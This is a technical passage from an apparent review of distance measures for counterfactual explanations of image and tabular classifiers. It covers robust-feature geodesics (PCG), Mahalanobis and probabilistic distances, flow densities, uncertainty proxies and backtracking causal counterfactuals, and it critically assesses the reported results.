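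Neither LPIPS nor one minus the cosine similarity is a metric, because both can be zero for two different images and both can break the triangle inequality. For example, if three codes point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, one minus the cosine is 0.29 between neighbours but 1 between the outer two.

### Whose features should count

A distance can use the explained model's own features, as RSGD-C does to measure steps. Such a distance measures how much a change affects the model, which is what the explanation is about. However, it can't separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Suppose adding a smile and adding a faint pattern of pixels produce the same activations in the model's last hidden layer. The model then gives both images the same prediction, and in that layer both are the same distance from the query.

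Qiao and colleagues' method, CECAS, uses only part of the explained model's features. They train a VAE to split the features into a part that causes the label and a part that merely accompanies it, on the assumption that the two are independent. The search then penalizes changes to the second part. When ACE made women look older, it sometimes put dark patches on their chins, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the link between beards and age in men. CECAS avoids such patches.

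But if the classifier does use beards to judge age, the patches are evidence of how it works, and removing them hides that evidence. Qiao and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen. As they raised the penalty, fewer predictions flipped, and they concluded that many of the easy flips had relied on such shortcuts.

The alternative is to use a separate network. In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues measure proximity with features from a VGGFace2 network. They argue that this network was less likely to share the explained model's biases because it had learned a different task from about ten times as much data. They also use its predictions as a reference. A counterfactual succeeds if the explained model's prediction differs from the reference, since this exposes a mistake in the explained model.

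An adversarial example would easily pass that test because it flips the explained model's prediction, probably leaves the referee's prediction unchanged, and stays close to the query. The method depends on its VAE decoder being unable to generate such examples.

A distance taken from a separate network also depends on what that network was trained to distinguish. Rodríguez and colleagues trained one smile classifier on photographs in which men smiled and women didn't. A counterfactual that changes the person's apparent gender would reveal this bias. But a face-verification network is likely to classify that image as a different person, so a search that minimised distance in the network's features would tend to change only the mouth and miss the bias.

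### The argument that no distance is enough

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that looking for a better distance is a mistake. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A counterfactual search and an attack solve the same problem, which is to find the input nearest to the query that gets a different, chosen output.
2. Their results still differ in value. Telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 explains something, and an invisible pattern of pixels doesn't.
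3. The choice of distance doesn't account for this difference. Wachter and colleagues preferred distances that favour few changes, but attacks that alter a single, visible pixel make as few changes as possible and explain nothing.
4. Plausibility doesn't account for it either. The world is full of manipulated pictures, and adversarial images can still work after someone prints them and photographs the prints with a poor camera.
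5. What remains is the meaning of the entries. People understand what an income is, whereas the redness of one pixel tells them nothing.

Browne and Swift conclude that explanation requires meaning, which a more sophisticated computation won't supply. Either the model's inputs must be things people understand, or researchers must find out what its hidden units represent. In their invented example, a network classifies an image as a building because a hidden unit for hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. At 0.87, the network would have classified the image as a car. Real units probably don't match single concepts so neatly. Browne and Swift cite work that found one unit that responds to many kinds of sports balls, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

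The argument works by elimination, so it covers only the distances it considers. One-pixel attacks show that sparse changes to pixels can be meaningless, but they don't rule out distances computed on features. No argument could rule out every distance, because a function could give 1 for any change that people find meaningful and 1,000 for any other change. The nearest counterfactual under that function would be meaningful whenever a meaningful one exists. Defining the function requires knowing which changes are meaningful, and the practical question is whether anyone can build something similar without knowing this first.

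The case against plausibility also has a gap. A printed adversarial image is possible but may still be very improbable among ordinary photographs, in which case a condition on probability would exclude it. Meaningful entries don't guarantee a good explanation either, since the law student's grade-point average of −1.6 was in a column that everyone understands.

Zaher and colleagues accept the point about plausibility but reject the one about distance. They argue that a suitably guided search can produce meaningful counterfactuals if it measures distance with a robust network.

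### Robust networks

A robust network learns from attacks on itself. At each step of this *adversarial training*, an attack looks for the small change $\delta$ that increases the loss most, and training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

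Suppose smiling and serious portraits differ by 10 units in the shape of the mouth and by 0.1 units in a faint skin texture. An ordinary classifier may rely mainly on the texture if it predicts the label slightly better. If attacks can change an image by up to 3 units, they can reverse the texture but not the mouth, so a robust network learns to rely on the mouth. Changing its prediction then requires changing something that people can see. Robust networks are often less accurate on ordinary images, as Jeanneret and colleagues point out.

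LPIPS uses the features of ordinary neural networks, so it shares their sensitivity to small, deliberately chosen changes in an image. Ghazanfari and colleagues changed images by at most 0.05 per pixel, choosing the changes to disturb the features as much as possible. For nearly every image, the LPIPS distance between the original and the altered copy was above 0.5, a level at which earlier work found that people can see a difference.

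They then retrained the channel weights on the human judgements, attacking one of the distorted patches at each step. The resulting metric, R-LPIPS, gave small distances for the same altered copies. Attacks also reduced its agreement with people's choice of patch somewhat less than they did for LPIPS. For distortions made by neural networks, agreement fell from 83% to 75% for R-LPIPS and from 84% to 70% for LPIPS.

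For a counterfactual search, it also matters whether a change that is small by R-LPIPS can flip a prediction without being meaningful. Ghazanfari and colleagues also tested this by searching for misclassified images within an R-LPIPS distance of 0.5 of the original. Their published examples show no visible change. The stronger version of this search reduced the accuracy of two networks trained against LPIPS-based attacks to 0.0% and 0.2%.

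So adversarial examples can exist at small distances even when the distance itself is hard to attack. However, R-LPIPS keeps the original network and retrains only its channel weights, and this test did not use a generator to restrict the images.

### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher and colleagues use a fully robust network and measure distance along the generator's surface. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), starts from a local ruler for small changes to an image:

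$$M_X(x)=\sum_k\frac{1}{N_k}\,J_k(x)^TJ_k(x).$$

Here $J_k$ is the matrix of rates at which the activations $h_k$ of layer $k$ change with each pixel, and $N_k$ is the number of those activations. Dividing by $N_k$ keeps large layers from dominating. The pullback metric is then $J^TM_XJ$, and a small step in latent space has the squared length

$$\sum_k\frac{1}{N_k}\,\|\text{change in }h_k\|_2^2.$$

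The layers come from a ResNet-50 image classifier trained to resist input changes with an $L_2$ norm of up to 3. They range from its first layer to its last stage, so the distance reflects both fine detail and overall shape. This network is separate from the model being explained, and its weights stay fixed.

The path is again a chain of codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$, with $T=10$ in the main experiments. Its energy has the same form as before, with features in place of pixels:

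$$E=\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k\frac{1}{N_k}\bigl\|h_k(G(z_{i+1}))-h_k(G(z_i))\bigr\|_2^2.$$

PCG encodes the query as $z_0$ and a real photograph from the target class as $z_T$. The first phase keeps both ends fixed and reduces the energy over 200 gradient steps. This gives an approximate geodesic, for example from the cat in the query to an arbitrary dog.

In the second phase, the dog's end of the path is free to move, and 300 further steps minimise

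$$E(z_0,\dots,z_T)+\lambda\,\ell\bigl(f(G(z_T)),y'\bigr).$$

The lowest possible energy of a long, evenly spaced chain is half the squared geodesic distance between its ends. The second phase therefore minimises a version of the Wachter objective in which $d$ is half the squared geodesic distance. PCG moves the path and its endpoint together, so it doesn't have to compute a new geodesic for every candidate.

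The energy would be zero if the whole chain collapsed onto the query, so minimizing it pulls the endpoint towards the query. The prediction loss keeps the endpoint in the target class. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. When Zaher and colleagues kept it at 0.0001 throughout, only 37% of endpoints were still in the target class at the end, compared with 95% under the growing schedule.

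Every 50 steps, PCG also *re-anchors* the path. It finds the codes on the path whose images the explained model assigns to the target class, and makes the one closest to the query the new endpoint. For example, if a path has eleven codes and the seventh is the first whose image the model classifies as a dog, PCG discards the last four and adds four new codes between the remaining seven.

One image takes 3.4 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 1.6 minutes for plain gradient descent on the codes and 5.7 for RSGD.

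### Results on animal faces

The main comparison uses AFHQ, a dataset of photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The explained models were ordinary classifiers, each trained to tell two of these classes apart. Besides REVISE and the two Riemannian searches, Zaher and colleagues tested the plain latent descent of Dombrowski and colleagues. The first five columns of numbers are distances from the query:

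| Method | Pixel $L_2$ | Ordinary features | Robust features | LPIPS | R-LPIPS | Semantic margin | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Plain latent descent | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 | −0.14 | 92% |
| RSGD | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 95% |

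The R-LPIPS column uses LPIPS with a robust network, which goes further than the retrained weights of Ghazanfari and colleagues.

REVISE's counterfactuals are the closest to the query in pixels but almost nine times as far from it as PCG's in robust features. Their LPIPS distance of 0.85 shows that the images changed visibly, so they aren't invisible attacks. However, they don't look convincingly like members of the target class.

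The *semantic margin* measures this more directly. It is the counterfactual's average distance to the 16 nearest training images outside the target class minus its average distance to the 16 nearest inside it, computed from the features of a robust network. A positive margin means the counterfactual is closer to the target class. Only PCG has a clearly positive margin. Its exact value is uncertain, because a later test with the same robust network and layers gives 0.42 instead of 0.74, but both values are far above the others.

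Flip rates are similar for all five methods, so PCG didn't get its shorter distances by leaving out many difficult cases.

### What keeps PCG away from adversarial examples

The formula for the metric suggests that steps in adversarial directions are short, although Zaher and colleagues explain the result by saying that the metric makes them long. The length of a step is the amount it changes the robust features, and adversarial training makes those features respond little to adversarial changes. In the example of the two portraits, reversing the texture flips the ordinary classifier's decision but adds almost nothing to the robust distance. Changing the mouth adds a lot, so the nearest counterfactual in robust features is the adversarial one.

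Something else must keep PCG away from such images, most likely its starting point. The endpoint begins as a real dog and moves towards the query through images on the path between them. The baselines all start at the query, where adversarial examples are closest.

One of the tests of $\lambda$ fits this reading. Zaher and colleagues compared the settings on examples that reached the target class under all of them. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.0001, the counterfactuals were only 0.05 from their queries by LPIPS, compared with 0.21 under the growing schedule. An animal classified as another species after such a small change may well be an adversarial example, although LPIPS alone isn't enough to tell.

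The choice of starting photograph seems to matter little. Zaher and colleagues ran PCG 15 times on each query, using a different photograph from the target class each time. For cats turned into dogs, the average LPIPS distance between the counterfactuals was about a fifth of that between two random dogs. This doesn't show how much PCG gains from having a real target image. One could find out by giving the baselines the same start, or by running both phases of PCG with ordinary features. The published tests of the full method vary the robust network, its layers, the path length and $\lambda$.

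Zaher and colleagues compared ordinary and robust features in the first phase, where both ends are real images. Paths based on robust features looked smoother than those based on ordinary features, which showed fading and sudden changes of class. This supports using robust features to move between two real images, but provides little evidence about where a free endpoint will settle.

Another experiment shows a clearer benefit of robustness. When plain latent descent had to flip a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one, the LPIPS distance fell from 0.89 to 0.41, and the images looked more plausible. The robust network's own prediction had to change, which requires a visible change to the picture. (The result explains the robust classifier, of course, and not the ordinary one that someone may actually be using.)

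The semantic margin works similarly, because it is positive only if the robust features have moved to the target class. An adversarial image that barely changes those features would score very well on robust distance but badly on semantic margin. Robust features may therefore be more useful for checking whether a counterfactual has reached its target class than for measuring how close it is to the query.

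### Weaknesses in the comparison

The robust distances in the table come from an Inception-V3 network, a different network from the one that guided the search. But both networks had adversarial training, and they are probably insensitive to many of the same changes. A method that keeps one robust network's features nearly constant is therefore likely to get small distances in another's features. PCG's distance is 82% lower than RSGD-C's in robust features but only 18% lower in the features of an ordinary VGG-16. PCG still comes first on the ordinary features, and this is better evidence for PCG than its larger lead on the robust ones.

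The columns for ordinary and robust features don't report geodesic lengths. They use the local ruler at the query for the whole change:

$$\sqrt{(x'-x)^T\,M_X(x)\,(x'-x)}.$$

The formula is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a feature is the square of a pixel's value. Raising the value from 1 to 3 changes the feature by 8, but its rate of change at the query is 2, so the formula gives 4. Turning a cat into a dog is a large change, so the formula could greatly overestimate or underestimate the distance. R-LPIPS compares the actual features of both images, and it puts REVISE about four times as far from the query as PCG, not nine times.

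RSGD and RSGD-C also ran without their uncertainty term, because the generator in this comparison was a GAN, which doesn't estimate its own error.

Diffusion methods are missing from the comparison, and ACE is a relevant rival because it gets visible changes with an ordinary pixel distance. It minimises

$$\ell\bigl(f(F(x')),y'\bigr)+\lambda\,d(x,x'),$$

where $d$ is $L_1$ or $L_2$, and $F$ adds some noise to the candidate and removes it with a diffusion model. This removes most fine adversarial patterns before they reach the classifier, so the search has to make changes that survive the filter. ACE then restores the original image outside the regions that changed.

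The filter makes the explained model harder to attack, with no retraining. But the search flips the prediction for the filtered image, and the final image may not flip the prediction. Jeanneret and colleagues report success rates of at least 95%, whereas Qiao and colleagues measured 77.5% for smiles and 63.5% for age on high-resolution portraits.

Zaher and colleagues limit their claims to latent searches with a fixed generator and an ordinary image classifier. PCG can't correct for a poor generator, and the robust network is reliable only on images similar to the everyday photographs it was trained on. They warn that the distance may not be meaningful for large changes or unfamiliar data. Chest X-rays, for example, would probably need a robust network trained on medical images, and they acknowledge that training one may be impractical where data or computing power is scarce.

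## Distances derived from probability and from causal models

A distance can also come from the data themselves, with no second network to train. If two features usually rise together, a change that raises both is ordinary, and a change that raises one and lowers the other is rare. The *Mahalanobis distance* makes the ordinary change shorter:

$$d_M(x,x')=\sqrt{(x'-x)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x'-x)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data, which holds the variance of each feature and measures how strongly each pair of features varies together.

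Suppose two features, such as standardised height and arm span, each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The steps $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have the same straight-line length, 1.41. But the data have a variance of 1.9 in the direction of $(1,1)$ and only 0.1 in the direction of $(1,-1)$, so the Mahalanobis lengths are $\sqrt{2/1.9}\approx1.03$ and $\sqrt{2/0.1}\approx4.47$.

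The Mahalanobis distance stays the same when a feature's units change, or under any other invertible linear recoding of the features, because $\Sigma$ changes to match. If a linear generator $x=\mu+Jz$ has standard Gaussian codes and an invertible $J$, then $\Sigma=JJ^T$, and this distance between two inputs equals the straight-line distance between their codes.

The distance also changes which counterfactual is nearest. The smallest Mahalanobis step that raises a linear score $w\cdot x+b$ by $m$ is

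$$\delta=\frac{m}{w^T\Sigma w}\,\Sigma w,$$

whereas the smallest $L_2$ step pointed along $w$ itself. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ shrinks patterns that seldom occur in the data. For images, these include most of the fine pixel patterns that make up adversarial examples.

But the multiplication also spreads the change to features that the model doesn't use. If a classifier uses only height, and its output changes once height rises by 1, the nearest counterfactual is $(1,0.9)$, at a distance of 1, while raising height alone gives a distance of 2.29. The person with longer arms is more realistic, but someone who reads the counterfactual as an explanation may conclude that the classifier uses arm span.

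### The probability behind the Wachter objective

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, arrive at a related distance by treating the search as a problem in probability. With squared losses, minimising

$$(f(x')-y')^2+\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

is the same as maximising the product of two bell curves. One is highest where the prediction equals $y'$. The other is a prior over counterfactuals, centred on the query, with a variance of $1/(2\gamma)$ in every direction. Nothing in this prior depends on the data, so the search can end where no data lie.

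Vaeth and colleagues point out that one can express a limit on distance as a prior, which is Gaussian for $L_2$ and Laplace for $L_1$. This makes the assumption behind a distance easier to see, but they leave the choice of distance to the user.

They check plausibility separately, by measuring how many more bits per pixel a learned generative model needs to encode the counterfactual than the query. An adversarial example should need many more. Two quite different images can need the same number of bits, so the difference in bits can't serve as a distance between them.

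Williams and colleagues change the prior itself. They treat the query and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same data distribution. If the data are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the joint prior is

$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\x'\end{pmatrix}\sim\mathcal N\left(\begin{pmatrix}\mu\\\mu\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma&\alpha\Sigma\\\alpha\Sigma&\Sigma\end{pmatrix}\right),$$

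where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the two resemble each other. The standard rule for conditioning a Gaussian gives the distribution of the counterfactual once we know the query:

$$\text{mean}=\mu+\alpha\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)=\mu+\alpha(x-\mu),$$
$$\text{covariance}=\Sigma-\alpha\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\alpha\Sigma=(1-\alpha^2)\,\Sigma.$$

For example, the children of very tall parents are taller than average but usually shorter than their parents, and the spread of heights in the population stays the same. At $\alpha=1$ the counterfactual is identical to the query, and at $\alpha=0$ it is an unrelated draw from the data.

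A simpler remedy would be to keep the Wachter prior and add a penalty for improbable inputs. Williams and colleagues tried this on toy data. The penalty moved the counterfactuals closer to the data, though not always close enough, and weakened the pull towards the chosen prediction.

### The distance and the metric conditions

Taking the negative logarithm of the conditional density and dropping constants gives the squared distance

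$$d_\alpha(x,x')^2=(x'-m)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x'-m),\qquad m=(1-\alpha)\mu+\alpha x.$$

This is a Mahalanobis distance from a point between the query and the mean of the data. (The paper's prose puts a minus sign before $\alpha x$, but its formula has a plus.) Williams and colleagues drop a factor of $1/(1-\alpha^2)$ from the exact logarithm. Changing the weight on the prediction loss can make up for this, but at a fixed weight the omission matters. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the factor would keep the search at the query, whereas without it $d_\alpha$ becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance from the query.

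That ordinary distance is a metric, provided $\Sigma$ is invertible. For $\alpha$ below 1, $d_\alpha$ is never negative, but it breaks all three of the other conditions. Take the two features from before, with a mean of $(0,0)$ and $\alpha=0.5$:

- The query $(2,2)$ is at distance 1.03 from itself and at distance 0 from $(1,1)$.
- From $(2,2)$ to $(0,0)$ is 1.03, but from $(0,0)$ to $(2,2)$ is 2.05.
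- From $(2,2)$ to $(1,1)$ is 0, and so is the distance from $(1,1)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$, but going directly from $(2,2)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$ is 0.51.

The asymmetry may be acceptable in a search, which always starts from the query. The first failure is more serious because it favors changes unrelated to the prediction when the query is unusual. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated, the query is $(-1,3)$, and the prediction changes when the first feature reaches 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, the nearest counterfactual is $(1,1.5)$. The second feature has moved halfway to the average, although it has no effect on the prediction.

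The mean may also be a poor target. If half the data lie around −5 and half around 5, each half with a standard deviation of 1, a single Gaussian fitted to all the data peaks at 0, where the true density is over 100,000 times lower than at either centre. Image datasets with several classes have this problem, since the average of images of bags, shirts and shoes isn't an image of any of these items.

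### Results on images and tables

Williams and colleagues nevertheless fitted one Gaussian to the pixels of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, after a transformation that stretches the values near black and white. They compared counterfactuals that the classifier labelled with 99% certainty. When a bag was changed into a T-shirt, searching with $L_2$ produced a noisy outline of sleeves, while searching with their distance produced clear sleeves. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.99 to 0.3 made garments more typical of their class. Williams and colleagues judged these images by eye. They also had to add a little noise to every pixel to make $\Sigma$ invertible, and the amount of noise determines how much a change in a nearly constant pixel counts toward the distance.

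For tables, they used CARLA, a software library for comparing counterfactual methods. They replaced the distance in four methods and made 3,000 counterfactuals with each version on each of four datasets. Their main score was the share of a counterfactual's five nearest records that have the chosen label. They also counted unnecessary changes, meaning features that could return to their original value without undoing the flip. These are the results for the Wachter search, with the original distance before the arrow and the new one after it:

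| Dataset | $L_2$ from query | Neighbours with the chosen label | Unnecessary changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.009 → 0.018 | 6% → 12% | 4.9 → 3.9 |
| Rice | 0.091 → 0.122 | 18% → 42% | 2.5 → 2.9 |
| Home equity credit | 0.069 → 0.078 | 11% → 19% | 1.8 → 6.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.006 → 0.010 | 29% → 34% | 7.6 → 7.2 |

The share of neighbours rose in all 16 pairings of method and dataset, but the $L_2$ distance from the query also rose in 15 of them. Going further past the decision boundary tends to bring a counterfactual among more records of the target class, whichever distance guides it. The $L_2$ distance fell only for FACE on the Rice data. FACE moves from record to record through a network of neighbours, and with the new distance it ended entirely among records of the target class. A comparison at equal $L_2$ distance would show how much of the gain in the other pairings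 comes from a better direction.

Even the improved shares are low. On Adult, about seven in eight neighbours of a Wachter counterfactual still had the wrong label. With C-CHVAE, which searches latent codes, all the neighbours had the right label, but the counterfactuals were about eleven times as far from the query as Wachter's.

Williams and colleagues attribute the extra changes on the home equity data to the shape of the distribution. As in the smaller arm-span example, the data vary far more in some directions than in others, and the direction of greatest variation is of little use to the classifier. The search therefore has to use directions with less variation, each of which combines many features.

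### A survey on satisfying explanations

Williams and colleagues also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two counterfactuals they found more satisfying and why. Each person made 12 choices about one dataset. The counterfactuals came from FACE, DiCE and the new approach with a middling $\alpha$. FACE returns real records that may be far from the query, whereas DiCE, which adds a reward for diversity to the Wachter objective, stays close to it.

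The researchers had expected people to prefer FACE and to like DiCE least. But the only statistically significant result was that people preferred DiCE to FACE on LUCAS, a synthetic dataset about the causes of lung cancer ($p=0.014$). The study compared three pairs of methods on each of three datasets, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

People's written reasons suggest a preference for distant counterfactuals. In 1,003 choices about credit and income, at least 68 people cited more detail or information as a reason, and ten cited fewer changes. Some rejected a counterfactual because its changes seemed too small to bring the promised result. On LUCAS, people instead weighed how unpleasant each change would be (one wrote, "i take yellow fingers over anxiety any day").

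Williams and colleagues conclude that people liked distant counterfactuals because these seemed to offer a detailed plan, though most respondents did not give that reason. The conclusion goes against the usual assumption that a smaller distance makes a better explanation, but the question was about satisfaction. Someone can be satisfied with a long list of changes and still misunderstand which of them affected the prediction.

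### Densities estimated by a flow

A normalizing flow can estimate densities that are far from Gaussian, such as data with several clusters. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, train one on the codes of an autoencoder. Their method, PLACE, searches for a code $z'$ that minimises a weighted sum of four terms: a penalty for missing the target class, the straight-line distance between codes, the LPIPS distance between images, and

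$$-\log p(z'\mid y'),$$

which is small where the flow finds many codes of the target class.

The flow gives the density of one code at a time rather than a distance between two, so PLACE still needs two ordinary distances to stay near the query. On handwritten digits, PLACE reached a log density of −120.7, compared with −134.1 for CLARITY, a method that trains classifiers on the codes, and −135.7 for REVISE. But it ended up farther from the query, at an $L_2$ distance of 16.0, compared with about 13.8 for the other two.

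On celebrity faces the density was a poor guide to quality:

| Method | Log density (higher is better) | LPIPS from query | Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLACE | −1,951 | 0.21 | 124 |
| CLARITY | −2,210 | 0.24 | 105 |
| REVISE | −1,909 | 0.95 | 443 |

The Fréchet inception distance compares the network features of a set of generated images with those of real images. REVISE had the best density and by far the least realistic images, while CLARITY had the worst density and the most realistic images.

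One possible reason is that the densest point of a distribution need not resemble its typical members. In a 512-dimensional standard Gaussian, the log density is about 256 higher at the origin than at a typical code, even though almost no codes lie near the origin. A search that keeps raising the density can therefore leave the region that the generator learned from, and requiring a minimum density wouldn't prevent this. The decoder may also turn a probable code into a bad image.

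Densities also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose median income is £30,000 and the logarithm of income follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. On the logarithmic scale the density peaks at £30,000, but in pounds it peaks at about £23,400. The population is the same, so anyone who claims that one counterfactual is more probable than another needs to specify the scale.

### Uncertainty as a stand-in for distance

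In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) try to define the qualities of a good counterfactual through the explained model's uncertainty. They train an ensemble, a group of models for the same task, and measure total uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction, which ranges from 0 to 1 bit for two classes. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the *aleatoric* part, which comes from overlapping classes. The rest is the *epistemic* part, which comes from disagreement between the models, usually where data are sparse.

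If two models both give a class a probability of 50%, total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.53 bits of it are epistemic. Sokol and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty to measure plausibility, because a counterfactual with low epistemic uncertainty should lie near known data.

They tried using total uncertainty to measure proximity. The nearest counterfactual lies just across the decision boundary, where the model is least certain, so they looked for points that belong to the target class but have high uncertainty. This measure can fail because the boundary can extend far from the query, and points all along it are equally uncertain.

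They tested this on nine tabular datasets with ensembles of 20 networks. On the "bank" dataset, the proxy's counterfactuals were 398 units from their queries, measured with each column scaled by its MAD, compared with 23 for a search that maximised the target probability and ignored proximity. On the "home" dataset, the proxy did better than that search, at 61 compared with 103, but Sokol and colleagues judge that it "severely underperforms" overall.

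Adding ordinary $L_1$ and $L_2$ distances to the full method cut the distance on the bank data from 170 to 2.1, but it also lowered the average probability of the target class from 95% to 82%. The method used uncertainty to keep counterfactuals plausible, but it still needed a distance to keep them close to the original inputs.

In an appendix, Sokol and colleagues suggest a different probabilistic proxy, the likelihood $p(x'\mid x)$ of drawing $x'$ when the current point is $x$. A method would draw several candidates around the query, move to the one with the highest target probability, and repeat until the prediction flips. They illustrate the idea with a toy example but don't test it.

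They motivate it partly by questioning whether distance should be symmetric, since a person can grow older but not younger. Yet for continuous features they propose a Gaussian centred on $x$ with a fixed covariance. Its likelihood is the same in both directions, and it ranks candidates exactly as the Mahalanobis distance with that covariance does. Allowing only increases in age would require a different distribution. The proposal adds more for categorical features, where a change from one job to another could be more likely than a change to a third.

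### Measuring the change in causes

Covariance records which features vary together but not why. A *structural causal model* adds this by giving each variable a law,

$$x_i=f_i(\text{causes of }x_i,\;u_i),$$

where the unobserved *noise variable* $u_i$ stands for everything else that affects $x_i$. Suppose income $r$ and savings $s$, both in units of £10,000 above the average, follow

$$r=u_r,\qquad s=2r+u_s,$$

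with independent standard Gaussian noise. People with £10,000 more income then have £20,000 more in savings on average, and $u_s$ is how far someone's savings depart from what their income would suggest.

Suppose we ask what would have been different if a person with average income and savings had £20,000 more in savings. An *interventional* counterfactual sets savings to the new value, cuts their link to income and leaves income unchanged. A *backtracking* counterfactual keeps both laws and uses the smallest change in the noise that would have produced the higher savings. Here $u_r$ rises by 0.8 and $u_s$ by 0.4, so the person would also have earned £8,000 more.

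Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, apply this idea to images with a method called DeepBC. Each law is a flow or VAE that they train separately. DeepBC runs the laws backwards to recover the query's noise, finds new noise values that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\|u_i'-u_i\|_2^2$$

while meeting the target, and runs the laws forwards again. The user chooses the weights, with larger ones for noise that should be harder to change. If the laws are invertible and the weights positive, the square root of this sum is a metric.

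Causal distance can reverse the order of two candidates. Take the average person again, with equal weights:

| Candidate | Change in $(r,s)$ | Change in $(u_r,u_s)$ | Feature distance ($L_2$) | Causal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns £10,000 more, has £20,000 more in savings | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 2.24 | 1 |
| Earns £10,000 more, has the same savings | (1, 0) | (1, −2) | 1 | 2.24 |

The person with unchanged savings is closer in features but further away in causes, because something must have offset the savings that normally come with a higher income.

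DeepBC usually generates counterfactuals about the variables themselves, such as what a person's face would have looked like with a beard. To explain a classifier, one adds its prediction as a final variable that depends on the image. If the image is the only other variable, DeepBC becomes a search that uses the straight-line distance between latent codes. DeepBC can add the causal structure among named variables to such a search.

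Kladny and colleagues illustrated the effect of that structure with celebrity photographs, using a causal graph in which age and gender affect both beards and baldness. They asked for a beard on an elderly woman, with as few changes to the noise as possible. DeepBC changed her gender, which in turn increased baldness without adding to the distance. A version that counted changes in the attributes themselves also changed her gender but left baldness as it was.

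The baldness makes the picture consistent with the assumed causes, but whether it is desirable depends on the use. If the model being explained detects beards and ignores head hair, the baldness adds nothing to the explanation, and a causal distance does not penalize it.

### When the causal model is wrong

In the income example, the Mahalanobis distances of the two candidates are also 1 and 2.24. This is no coincidence. When all laws are linear, the noise is standard Gaussian and the weights are equal, causal distance and Mahalanobis distance are the same. The graph then makes no difference to the distance. One can fit the same data with savings as the cause of income,

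$$s=\sqrt5\,v_s,\qquad r=0.4\,s+\sqrt{0.2}\,v_r,$$

and every pair of people stays as far apart as before.

The choice of graph affects the counterfactual once the weights differ. Suppose the average person had earned £10,000 more. With income as the cause, only $u_r$ can produce the extra income, so savings rise by £20,000 whatever the weights. The reversed graph wrongly makes the rise in savings depend on the weights. Savings rise by £20,000 under equal weights, but by only £12,500 if changes to the savings noise count four times as much.

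Kladny and colleagues compared several noise distances on a version of MNIST in which thicker digits are also brighter, using each distance to generate counterfactuals with a changed thickness. When the model treated thickness as the cause of brightness, all the distances gave the same answer. When they reversed the arrow and retrained the model, the answers differed. If the answer depends on the distance, the model must include a cause of the variable being changed. Comparing distances is therefore a partial check on a causal graph, though it doesn't show which arrow is wrong.

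A correct graph isn't enough if the noise isn't identifiable. Suppose the law for savings is $s=2r+u_s$ for incomes up to £5,000 above the average and $s=2r-u_s$ for higher ones. Because $u_s$ is as likely to be positive as negative, this law produces the same distribution of data as the original. Even an experiment that assigned incomes at random couldn't distinguish the two laws.

A person with an average income and savings £10,000 above average has $u_s=1$. If she had earned £10,000 more, her savings would be £30,000 above average under the original law but still £10,000 above average under the alternative. Of two people who do earn £10,000 more than her, the one with savings £30,000 above average is at distance 1 from her under the original law and the one with savings £10,000 above average is at distance 2.24, and these distances swap under the alternative.

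Requiring savings to rise with $u_s$ at every income would rule out the alternative. Kladny and colleagues cite results showing that causal laws can be identified, up to simple transformations, under conditions like this one. The noise behind an image is harder to identify because it has many dimensions with no natural order, and one could rotate it by an angle that depends on the causes without changing the data. Researchers generally can't recover the graph, or even variables such as age and baldness, from images alone.

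DeepBC also assumes that the variables have no unobserved common causes and that each observation corresponds to a single noise value. If the true law is $x=u^2$, an observation of 4 could come from noise of 2 or −2. A counterfactual with $u=3$ is then 1 or 5 away, and the observation doesn't determine which. VAEs meet the second assumption only approximately, and GANs and diffusion models generally don't meet it. To include these models, Kladny and colleagues suggest searching over the query's noise and the counterfactual's noise together.

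## Comparing counterfactuals with one another

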